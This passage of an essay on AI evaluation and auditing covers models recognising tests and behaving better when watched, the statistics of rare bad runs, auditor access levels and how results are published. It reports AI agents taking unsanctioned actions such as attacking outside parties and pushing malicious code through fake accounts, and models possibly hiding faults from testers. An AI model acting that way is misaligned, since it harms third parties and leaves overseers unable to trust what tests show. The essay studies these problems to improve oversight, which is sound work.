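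A behaviour test depends much more on what the model believes. The tester wants to know what the model does when it thinks the consequences are real, and a model that has spotted the test doesn't think that. It may behave well because it respects its limits or because it thinks someone is checking, and the score would be the same in both cases.

Even a system without intelligence can detect a test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. US regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where a car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Software in the cars recognised the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. It switched the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road.

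In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University put portable instruments on three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned the work and published the results in May 2014. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that much and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. A BMW X5 mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which showed that a diesel car could meet it there. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, then admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to beat the laboratory test. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

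AI testing differs from the Volkswagen case in two ways. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise tests, but an AI model can learn to recognise them without anyone intending it, so an honest developer may have the same problem. Also, anyone with the right instruments can measure a car's exhaust, but records of what AI agents do in ordinary use are mostly private.

In an OpenAI study similar to a road measurement, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests with how they handled comparable situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, whereas Volkswagen's cars did better in tests than on the road. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. But telling it the evaluation's true purpose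 changed its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose changed it substantially in the other. This suggests that a model can look worse than it is if it misunderstands a test.

Another experiment found a change in the more worrying direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tentative post on the LessWrong forum, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions included a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The added line also disclosed what the test was for, which Hsu and Arnesen had found was what mattered, so the conflict with their results seems to be only apparent.

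A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic linked the suspicion to the model's behaviour in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Opus 5, as cheema noted. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that test awareness had also risen in Chinese models, from almost nothing to near the American level within months.

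Good results are therefore hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in simulations based on the July attack, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from training or from the models noticing the test. METR found it mildly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models could have learned to hide them.

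Bad results are easier to interpret, though a developer may object that a model attacked someone only because it believed the person was simulated. Mythos 5 used poor arguments to reach that belief about a real person, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

### What do ten bad runs out of 122 mean?

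Chance limits what a test can show even if no model cheats or notices anything. In AISI's July 2026 evaluation, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Another 122 runs would probably have given a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range in which the underlying rate probably lies:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

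Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.082 and *n* = 122, the interval runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%. The textbook shortcut, *p* ± 1.96 √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* ), is unreliable when bad runs are rare. For one bad run in 35, its lower end would be −2.7%.

The 8.2% is correct as arithmetic, but it mixes very different models. AISI gave 43 of the runs to Mythos 5, 35 to GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 44 to five more models:

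| Model | Bad runs | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The pooled rate of 8.2% is an average of the models' rates, weighted by how many runs each model got. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, about 26 would have been bad at the same rate of bad behaviour. If it had left Mythos 5 out, there would have been one bad run in 79, or 1.3%. The pooled rate therefore depends on how AISI divided the runs as well as on the models, and it would badly mislead someone deciding whether to use Mythos 5.

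The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is probably not just luck, even though their intervals overlap a little. If the two models were equally prone to this behaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had at most one of their ten bad runs only about 2% of the time. The clean record of the other five models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model as prone to the behaviour as Mythos 5 would have no bad runs in nine about one time in eight.

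All these calculations assume that the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used, so trouble in one run made trouble in another more likely. Several runs also had the same mistake in their instructions. The 122 runs therefore provide less information than 122 independent runs would.

Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this:

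effective number of runs = *n* / ( 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* )

where *m* is the number of runs in each connected group and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. AISI hasn't published a figure for *ρ*. As an illustration, groups of ten with *ρ* = 0.1 would reduce 122 runs to the equivalent of 64, and widen the interval to about 3.6% to 17.5%. NIST argued in a document on the statistics of AI testing, AI 800-3, that testers should explicitly adopt a statistical model when they analyse their results. If they publish it too, readers can see which assumptions of this kind an interval depends on.

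### What can a clean result prove?

If a model never misbehaves in 300 independent runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 1%. A model that misbehaves at rate *r* has a (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰ chance of completing all 300 runs cleanly, and that chance is 5% when *r* is almost exactly 1%. More generally, after *n* clean runs, the tester can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

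A rate of 1% would be intolerable for an agent that a bank runs thousands of times a day. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, a tester would need 30,000 clean runs. At $168 each, the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the bill would rise from about $50,000 for 300 runs to about $5 million.

The rule also holds only if the tester notices every bad run. If a monitor catches only half of them, 300 apparently clean runs put the rate below 2%, not 1%. Anthropic's search for cases in which Claude had got into real systems also depended on its detectors. After finding that its first search had missed some transcripts, Anthropic scanned about 481 million. It used a filter to find signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the filter flagged. The scan found the four known incidents and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but the filter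 and Claude could have missed some incidents.

One test that produces a dangerous behaviour can prove that the danger exists, but a system can't be proven safe by tests that don't, however many are run. Those tests only put an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs, and that limit never reaches zero and applies only to the situations tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* accepts that testing before release is necessary, but argues that control should rest mainly on releasing models in stages, monitoring their use and handling incidents well.

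Clean results are still some evidence that a model behaves well. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a bad habit which would show up in 5% of runs. A model with the habit would produce 60 clean runs in a row less than 5% of the time, so after seeing them the tester should lower the chance of the habit to about 4%. But if half of all models with the habit would recognise the test and behave, the same 60 runs lower the chance only to about 34%, and repeating the test can't bring it below 33%. To lower it further, the tester needs a different test that those models wouldn't recognise.

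Varied tests also find problems that repetition misses. If a model always misbehaves in one kind of situation out of fifty and never in the others, a tester who picks one kind at random and repeats it 300 times has a 2% chance of finding the problem. Picking a kind at random for each run raises that chance to 99.8%.

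## How does a tester get access to systems that companies keep private?

Outside testers mostly see what a developer agrees to show them. Anyone can use a public chatbot, but a tester needs the company's help to turn off a closed model's filters, read its hidden reasoning or find out what its agents do inside the company. Deeper access lets testers answer more questions, but it also exposes the company to more risk.

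### The rungs of access

The lowest level of access is the public product. A tester with an ordinary subscription gets the same product as customers, including its filters. This is the right access for testing whether a chatbot encourages an unhappy teenager to hurt herself, and the company risks little beyond embarrassment. But the tester can't be sure which model is answering. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model answers, so someone measuring Fable 5.2's hacking ability could end up scoring the other model. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may also send some users, or requests at certain times of day, to a different model, so two testers can get different results from the same product.

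Developers also sell access through an interface for programmers, or API. Software can use it to send thousands of requests to a chosen version of a model. This lets a tester measure how often a behaviour occurs, connect the model to tools and put it on a cyber range. The company takes little extra risk if the model is already on sale, but a leak about an unreleased model could tell competitors what is coming.

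A tester can use a version of a model with its safeguards off, as AISI did for Zero Energy, to find out what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed. A tester who also has the protected version can measure how much protection the safeguards add. But the company has to trust the tester with a model that will help with almost anything, and a thief who stole the tester's login would get the same help. The tester could also have an accident, as AISI did in July.

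The next level of access covers the model's reasoning text and its internals. The reasoning text is what a model writes for itself before it answers, and many products hide it or show only a summary. It can reveal that a model cheated deliberately or suspected a test, although models often leave this out. The internals include the weights, which are the numbers a model learned in training, and the activations, which are the values it computes as it works. A tester who has them can look for signs of test awareness that are missing from the reasoning text, or train the model further to see whether a hidden ability appears. Testers call partial access of this kind "grey-box" and full access "white-box". The company risks losing the model if someone copies the weights.

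The highest level of access is to company records and staff, which a tester needs to find out whether a company keeps its promises. Meeting notes and decision logs can show whether managers overruled a safety team, and records of computing use can point to an undisclosed model. By sharing this material, the company risks leaks of its plans, lawsuits over what the records contain and, if the tester also works for a competitor, the spread of trade secrets. Privacy law and export controls may also limit what it can share.

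A tester can have part of a high level of access without the rest. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, saw the agents' reasoning but could not examine OpenAI's response.

Companies have good reason to worry about theft. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues, who suggest borrowing protections from other industries. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on laptops the company monitors. Before a merger, companies often use "clean teams", people who may read confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

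A newer method is the secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where a tester can run questions on a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. This would reduce the risk that test questions leak to the developer. Anthropic and AISI have tried it with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems outside commercial use. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined.

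### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | API access to several versions, reasoning text, filters on or off, a few documents and interviews | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new cyberattacks |
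| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Grey-box access, removal of all safeguards, samples of logs and training data, computing records, interviews across departments | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model, all relevant staff, authority to examine any decision | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
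| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, unannounced inspections by several teams | The company is keeping an agreement, even if it has tried to cheat |

At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's word for whatever it can't test directly. It can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious mismatches between the company's policy and its documents. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, which could expose a company that reported only the flattering ones, and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. At either level the auditor can catch carelessness but assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

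Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice because, when they surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside testers had no more access than ordinary customers. The few with more access usually examined a model only once and seldom looked at how the company was run. The group counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the group work at METR, but the label is not high praise, since AAL-1 is the lowest level.

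They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and ways to protect secrets. The Hugging Face investigation went beyond AAL-1 in one way, because it had detailed information about past incidents, which belongs to AAL-2. But it was too brief and narrow to count as an AAL-2 audit.

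The top two levels aren't feasible yet because much of the technology for them is missing. An AAL-3 auditor has to account for a company's computing well enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. This requires records that the company can't secretly alter, and cryptographic proof that a particular model came from a particular training run. The auditor also needs software that detects when a model's behaviour has drifted since the last check.

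At AAL-4 the auditor can't trust even the company's hardware. Chips would have to produce proof of what they were running, and inspectors would destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues compare this to checking compliance with an arms control treaty, and think the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. They suggested AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon after they wrote.

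### One claim at two levels

Suppose a company states that "our internal agents are monitored". To check this claim for the company's coding agent, an AAL-1 auditor would read the description of the monitoring system, interview the person in charge and get a signed statement that the system is running. The auditor might catch an obvious contradiction, such as a policy that promises constant monitoring when the manager says it starts next month. Otherwise, the auditor could report that the documents are consistent with what staff said about this agent, but not whether the monitoring works or whether anyone monitors the research department's agents.

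An AAL-2 auditor could use computing records to list last week's agent runs, pick 300 at random and check whether each has a monitoring log. If all 300 did, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the listed runs went unmonitored. It could then have agents attempt 20 harmless but forbidden actions. If the monitor flagged 14, its true detection rate for such actions would probably be between 48% and 85%. The auditor could also interview engineers to find out what happens after an alert, including whether anyone reads alerts at weekends.

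The auditor could then report that the company monitors nearly all the agents on the list, but that the monitor misses a substantial share of forbidden actions. The auditor still couldn't rule out that the company had kept some agents off the list.

The claim must also be more precise before anyone audits it. In July AISI could truthfully have made a similar claim about its systems, even though it wasn't watching the agents as they worked. An auditor should make the company specify which agents it means, whether the monitor can stop an action or only record it, and how soon a person responds.

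### How companies grant access now

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can't demand a model, so it depends on voluntary arrangements. Companies give it some models before release, and it also tests released ones. It chooses which risks to examine, but the company's timetable affects how thoroughly it can examine them. AISI wrote in 2024 that its standard tests take one to two weeks and its deepest ones several weeks. A company that hands over a model ten days before launch leaves too little time for the deepest tests before release.

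AISI publishes only some of its results, and outsiders can't tell whether it agreed with companies to withhold any of the rest. Brundage and colleagues write that companies across the industry sometimes don't even name the testers they used.

CAISI has agreements with five American developers. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's AI policy. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives some of the terms:

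- **Timing.** CAISI can test models before and after release. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on models that were still unreleased.
- **Scope.** The work concentrates on national security. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and officials from other agencies may take part, including in classified settings.
- **Publication.** The announcement contains nothing on whether CAISI may publish a result without the company's consent. It does promise to inform the government and encourage voluntary improvements to products.

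*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that CAISI's tests may be rigorous but aren't independent of the industry, partly because CAISI relies on voluntary agreements. The missing publication terms matter more in practice, because CAISI could have excellent access to American models and still leave the public no better informed about them.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a presidential order of 2 June, created another route to access. It gives a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. Developers may ask whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides. Developers may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The benchmarks are classified,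 and access is subject to nondisclosure rules. The order doesn't authorise any licensing requirement.

The detailed framework isn't public either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so companies that expect to be tested helped to shape its terms. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log who did. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. Testing these versions makes the results more relevant to customers, but leaves companies less time to fix what the government finds. Thirty days is enough for AISI's standard tests and perhaps its deepest ones, but not for an AAL-2 audit.

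In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. Liu proposed adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and don't depend on developers for funding. They could check classified work, but the public would still have to trust their findings without being able to verify them.

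Private testers have to arrange their own access. METR gets models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, along with free computing credits, but Hatheway notes that testers without such relationships are often denied full access.

Outside auditors may soon have access too. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a plan in September that includes independent audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives 31 December as the deadline for hiring the auditors. The plan is nonbinding, as *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) notes. A company could meet the hiring deadline before its auditor sees any documents, so the assurance level of the first audits will be more informative than the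 hiring date.

### What if the company dislikes the result?

Under a voluntary arrangement, the company can release the model whatever the tester finds. It may also have some control over the report, as OpenAI did over METR's report on GPT-5. It can punish the tester by providing its next model later, with the safeguards on, or not at all, and could believably blame a tight schedule or a security concern.

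OpenAI doesn't seem to have done this to AISI. AISI published its unflattering report on GPT-6 Astra in September, and by December it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards off. That is encouraging, but AISI is backed by a government and companies want its good opinion. A small nonprofit would have less protection and might soften a report without anyone asking it to.

When a company won't let financial auditors see something important, the auditors say so in their opinion, and investors can take the refusal into account. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to treat unjustified refusals as a bad sign in the same way. A public testing body could list what access it requested for each model and what it received. The list would work best if it covered every large developer, because a company that refused what its four main competitors had granted would face pressure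 to explain why. But the list wouldn't reveal what the company was hiding, and only a law could compel the company to show it.

### Testing without permission

Crash testers can avoid much of this trouble by buying cars from dealers. A carmaker that dislikes its rating can't take the car back. Similarly, an AI tester can download an open-weight model, as CAISI could with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. With the weights, testers can remove safeguards, examine the model's internals and keep their questions secret from the developer. They can also repeat a test on the same model a year later, which is often impossible with a product the company keeps updating.

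Testers need enough computing power to run an open-weight model, and they usually have to wait for its release. By then people have copies, so a dangerous model can't be recalled. Testing before release therefore matters even more for open-weight models than for closed ones, yet the American framework leaves them out. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said that the framework relies on companies wanting the US government's approval, which Chinese developers don't care about. The developers' own governments could test the models before release, but an outside tester would still need permission.

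A tester can buy only a subscription or API access to a closed product. That access still lets the tester check whether the released product behaves the same way as the model the developer supplied for testing before release. The engineers who caught Volkswagen did something similar when they measured ordinary cars on the road.

An independent buyer can't test systems that aren't for sale, and these may be the most dangerous. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack, for example, was an unreleased prototype. A buyer also can't examine versions reserved for approved organisations, such as Mythos, or the way a company supervises its own agents. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds that a company's best-known product is well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere in the company. A tester that only buys products can't avoid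 this problem and should say so in its reports.

### Should the law protect testers?

People who test a system without permission may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit, because companies commonly forbid attempts to get round their safeguards. A tester who tries to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon looks just like someone who wants to build one. The June order also directs the US Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and it makes no exception for good-faith testing. This shouldn't affect someone who stays inside a private cyber range, but if an agent attacked outsiders, as some of AISI's did, an American tester would want to be able to prove that the attack was an accident.

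In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. That policy concerns security flaws, so it may not help someone who shows that a chatbot gives children dangerous advice. It also doesn't stop a company from suing a tester or closing their account.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a "safe harbour", a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. It would cover good-faith research and audits by people who follow established best practice. They also want to avoid a liability gap, in which a test harms someone and nobody is responsible. A sensible safe harbour would protect a tester who breaks a company's terms of use through the tester's own account, but not one whose agent attacks a third party's software project. It could also require testers to warn the developer before publishing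 a working attack.

The best objection is that criminals would claim to be testers. A company that sees someone extracting instructions for a nerve agent can't wait for a court to decide whether the person meant well. Testers could register with the company in advance, but then the company would know which accounts were theirs and could give them a safer product than everyone else gets. A public testing body could prevent this by keeping the register itself. The company could block a suspicious account at once, but would have to restore it if the body confirmed that the owner was a registered tester.

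## How should the findings be published?

A testing body can measure a model carefully and still mislead people by how it reports the result. A parent choosing a chatbot wants an answer in a minute or two, a bank's security team wants the numbers and the test conditions, and a minister may only want to know whether AI in general is getting more dangerous.

### Six ways to present a result

| Form | Who can use it | What readers can't see | How a developer could game it |
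|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Buyers and officials who have to decide yes or no | How close the product came to the line | Improve just enough to cross the line |
| Stars or a letter grade | Shoppers comparing similar products | Which fault lowered the grade | Make up for a serious fault with easy points elsewhere |
| Risk band, such as "low" or "high" | Parents and schools | Differences between products in the same band | Fix only the situations that the test covers |
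| Ranked index of companies | Journalists, investors, people looking for a job | Which products are dangerous, and whether even the leader is good enough | Publish better policies without changing how staff work |
| Narrative report on one model | Engineers, security teams, other testers | How rivals compare, unless the testers ran them too | Press for milder wording, then quote the kindest sentence |
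| Trend report without names | Ministers and researchers | Which company has the problem | There is little to gain by gaming it, but also little reason to improve |

A verdict that combines several faults depends heavily on how the publisher combines them. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. The chatbots failed on 90% of their answers about elections, but an answer could fail on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so more than half failed only on bias or sourcing. Someone who saw only the 90% figure would probably conclude that chatbots get almost everything about elections wrong.

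Common Sense Media uses five risk bands for children's use of AI: minimal, low, moderate, high and unacceptable. *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that its researchers judge how severe and how likely each harm is, then look up the risk on a grid. A severe harm counts as "high" even if it is unlikely, and as "unacceptable" if it is any more likely than that. A negligible harm never gets above "low". A severe harm that happens often enough decides the overall rating, which is not an average. This is sensible, because good help with algebra doesn't make up for encouraging a child to hurt himself.

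However, the grid uses words such as "infrequent" and "occasional" for likelihood instead of percentages, and Common Sense Media acknowledges that the ratings rest on its researchers' judgement. The bands are also wide. Common Sense Media has rated both ChatGPT 5 and the version of Gemini for under-13s "high", so a parent can't use the label to choose between them. The labels also don't explain why a rating changes over time. The version of Gemini for teenagers was "low risk" in August 2024, according to Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024), and "high risk" in 2025. The product may have got worse, or the testers may have asked harder questions.

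The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies rather than products. For its AI Safety Index, outside experts grade each company in areas such as risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic came first of seven companies with a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to keep far more capable AI under control. A company can advertise first place in a ranking even if every company in it did badly. The index may help an engineer decide where to work, but it can't help a hospital choose between two products from the same company.

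A narrative report can give the most detail, but few people will read all of it, and journalists will choose which finding goes in the headline. One journalist chose the fastest run on Zero Energy rather than the typical one.

### One chatbot, three reports

Suppose a testing body checks an invented chatbot called Wren. In 400 conversations, software plays a teenager who mentions suicidal thoughts. Half of the conversations are short, and Wren recognises the danger in 198 of 200. In the other half, the teenager chats for more than a hundred messages first, and Wren recognises the danger in 186 of 200. Overall, it scores 384 out of 400, or 96%.

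The body could report this in at least three ways:

| Form | What the public reads |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Wren passed our crisis test. |
| Risk band | Wren is high risk for teenagers. |
| Narrative report | Wren missed 1% of crises in short conversations and 7% in long ones (likely range for long ones: 4% to 11%). |

The pass mark is 95%, Common Sense Media's current minimum for detecting clear signs of a crisis. Wren passed narrowly, and with 400 conversations its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 93.6% to 97.5%, so it may not meet the standard. The result also depends on the mix of short and long conversations. If three-quarters had been long, Wren would have scored about 94.5% and failed. Its developer could therefore gain a pass by persuading the testers that teenagers mostly have short chats, which may be true.

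The risk band comes from the same numbers. A child's suicide is as severe as a harm can be, so on Common Sense Media's grid Wren is "high" if the testers rate that outcome "unlikely" and "unacceptable" if they rate it "infrequent". They can't choose between those ratings from Wren's 4% rate of missed crises alone, because most missed warnings don't end in a death. Wren's developer would quote the pass and its critics would quote the band, both accurately.

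Only the narrative version shows that long conversations are the problem. From that version, engineers would know what to fix, and a parent might decide to limit how long a child talks to Wren.

I would have a public testing body publish a narrative report on each model with a short summary in a fixed format, because someone else will write a summary if the body doesn't. It could add a risk band for finished products that children use. It should avoid giving the underlying model a single grade, since a hospital that monitors the model closely and a lonely teenager face very different risks from it. A yearly trend report would be useful to ministers, but only alongside the reports on named models.

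### What should each report contain?

Readers need seven facts to interpret a test result:

- The exact version tested, and whether the testers used the public website, the API or a special copy.
- Which safeguards were on.
- The number of runs and of separate tasks, and how the testers chose the tasks.
- The uncertainty, as a range around each important number.
- Who paid, including anyone who gave free computing time.
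- What the body withheld, why, and who has seen it.
- When the result expires.

Much of this list appears in the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it, and nothing otherwise. Only information in the report itself counts, even if the developer has published more elsewhere.

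STREAM also asks what score would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the testers decided this before the test. In one example answer, the testers register in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at troubleshooting laboratory work. A higher score would be only weak evidence of the skill, and would lead to more tests. A developer that followed this example would avoid Mowshowitz's complaint about unclear thresholds.

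McCaslin and colleagues also want each report to state how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant. A reader who learned that staff had two days and that one expert dissented would be more cautious about a reassuring conclusion.

STREAM's checklist has no item for who paid for a test or when its result expires. A public testing body needs to report both, though they matter less in STREAM's main use, where developers describe their own tests when they launch a model. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report could also get full marks for describing a bad test, and they warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. They expect to revise the standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared it with three developers' reports from before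 it existed, partly to find out which criteria are hard to meet.

The American government's draft guidelines (AI 800-2) cover more subjects but apply only to automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes their three parts, which cover choosing the aims and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The guidelines are voluntary and mainly for technical staff, though NIST also wanted to hear from people who buy AI systems and have to read the reports.

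In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in a guide for outside testers. The guide, *Best Practice* (2026), advises testers to decide what they are measuring before they start and to state this in the report. If they adjust the prompts along the way, they should record each change and its effect on the score. If a language model does the grading, they should compare a sample of its marks with human judgements. In the Wren test, an automated grader that accepted any mention of a helpline would have passed replies that gave the number and then went back to discussing methods.

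The International Network's guide doesn't cover red-team attacks, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results. STREAM's first version also leaves out red-team attacks. A public testing body would therefore have to write some of its own reporting rules for behaviour tests. I would have the rules cover what pressure or temptation the testers put in the scenario, how often the model suspected it was being tested, and whether the testers told the model its limits. Telling the model its limits made a big difference with GPT-6 Astra.

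Choosing an expiry date for a result is hard because AI models can gain new abilities every week or month, as Duffy points out in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools*. The body should withdraw a result early if the developer changes the model or its filters, or if somebody publishes a new jailbreak. A result can also become outdated when the world changes but the model stays the same. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a test of six models on election questions, notes that voting rules can change from one election to the next, so a chatbot that gave every deadline correctly in 2024 could mislead voters by giving the same answers in 2026.

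### What should the body keep secret?

Some details would help attackers more than other readers, such as instructions for a working jailbreak or a model's correct answer to a question about making a virus more dangerous. Test questions need protection too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private, and NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

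Anyone who decides what to withhold can distort the findings. A company can hold back the worst result, a government can protect its own industry, and a tester can leave out the run that makes its method look bad. McCaslin and colleagues write that the drug company Merck deliberately obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Many patients faced a serious heart risk in the meantime. Merck could have called the data commercially sensitive, so a public body should require a more specific reason before withholding anything.

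The body can often remove the dangerous part and publish the rest. STREAM includes a made-up question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen, the genetic change and the laboratory steps blacked out. Readers can still see what kind of task it is, what equipment the model may assume, and that the question is of about average difficulty. They could judge whether the test is serious without learning anything useful for an attack.

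Naming the product is a harder case. If the body reports that experts broke one chatbot's safeguards in twenty minutes and another's in forty hours, criminals will know which to try first. This risk justifies a delay while the developer repairs the weaker product, but I don't think it justifies permanent secrecy, because criminals can try several chatbots for themselves and most buyers can't run a red team.

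Delaying publication works well only if someone can use the time to fix the flaw. An open-weight model's developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so waiting leaves their users uninformed. The testing body should quickly warn the public that the model's safeguards are weak, but keep the method of attack private for as long as those copies remain in use.

Another compromise is to publish a summary and give officials the full report. Officials can then prepare for a threat without telling attackers about it. But the public can't check whether the summary is fair, and officials may have their own reasons to want the findings played down. STREAM offers a partial remedy for developers' reports, in which the developer gives the hazardous details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party makes a statement about them in the public report. A public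 testing body couldn't credibly vouch for its own summary, so it would need a reader who has security clearance and took no part in the work. A testing institute in another country might do this for most reports, though governments would probably refuse to share the most sensitive ones.

### Warning the developer first

Security researchers have long experience with this problem. If they publish a flaw at once, criminals can use it before the software's maker has a fix, but the maker may do nothing for years if no one else is told. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives a maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker meets the deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that people can install the fix. If the maker misses it, the team normally publishes anyway. In 2025 the team also began to announce the affected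 product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw.

A public testing body could copy most of this, including the early announcement, but 90 days is too long for many AI results. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 after about two months, so a report on the older model could have come out when few people still used it. Two weeks would be enough for a developer to check a finding that doesn't help attackers, such as Wren's trouble with long conversations. The body could keep the 90-day deadline for working attacks, and publish sooner if criminals were already using them.

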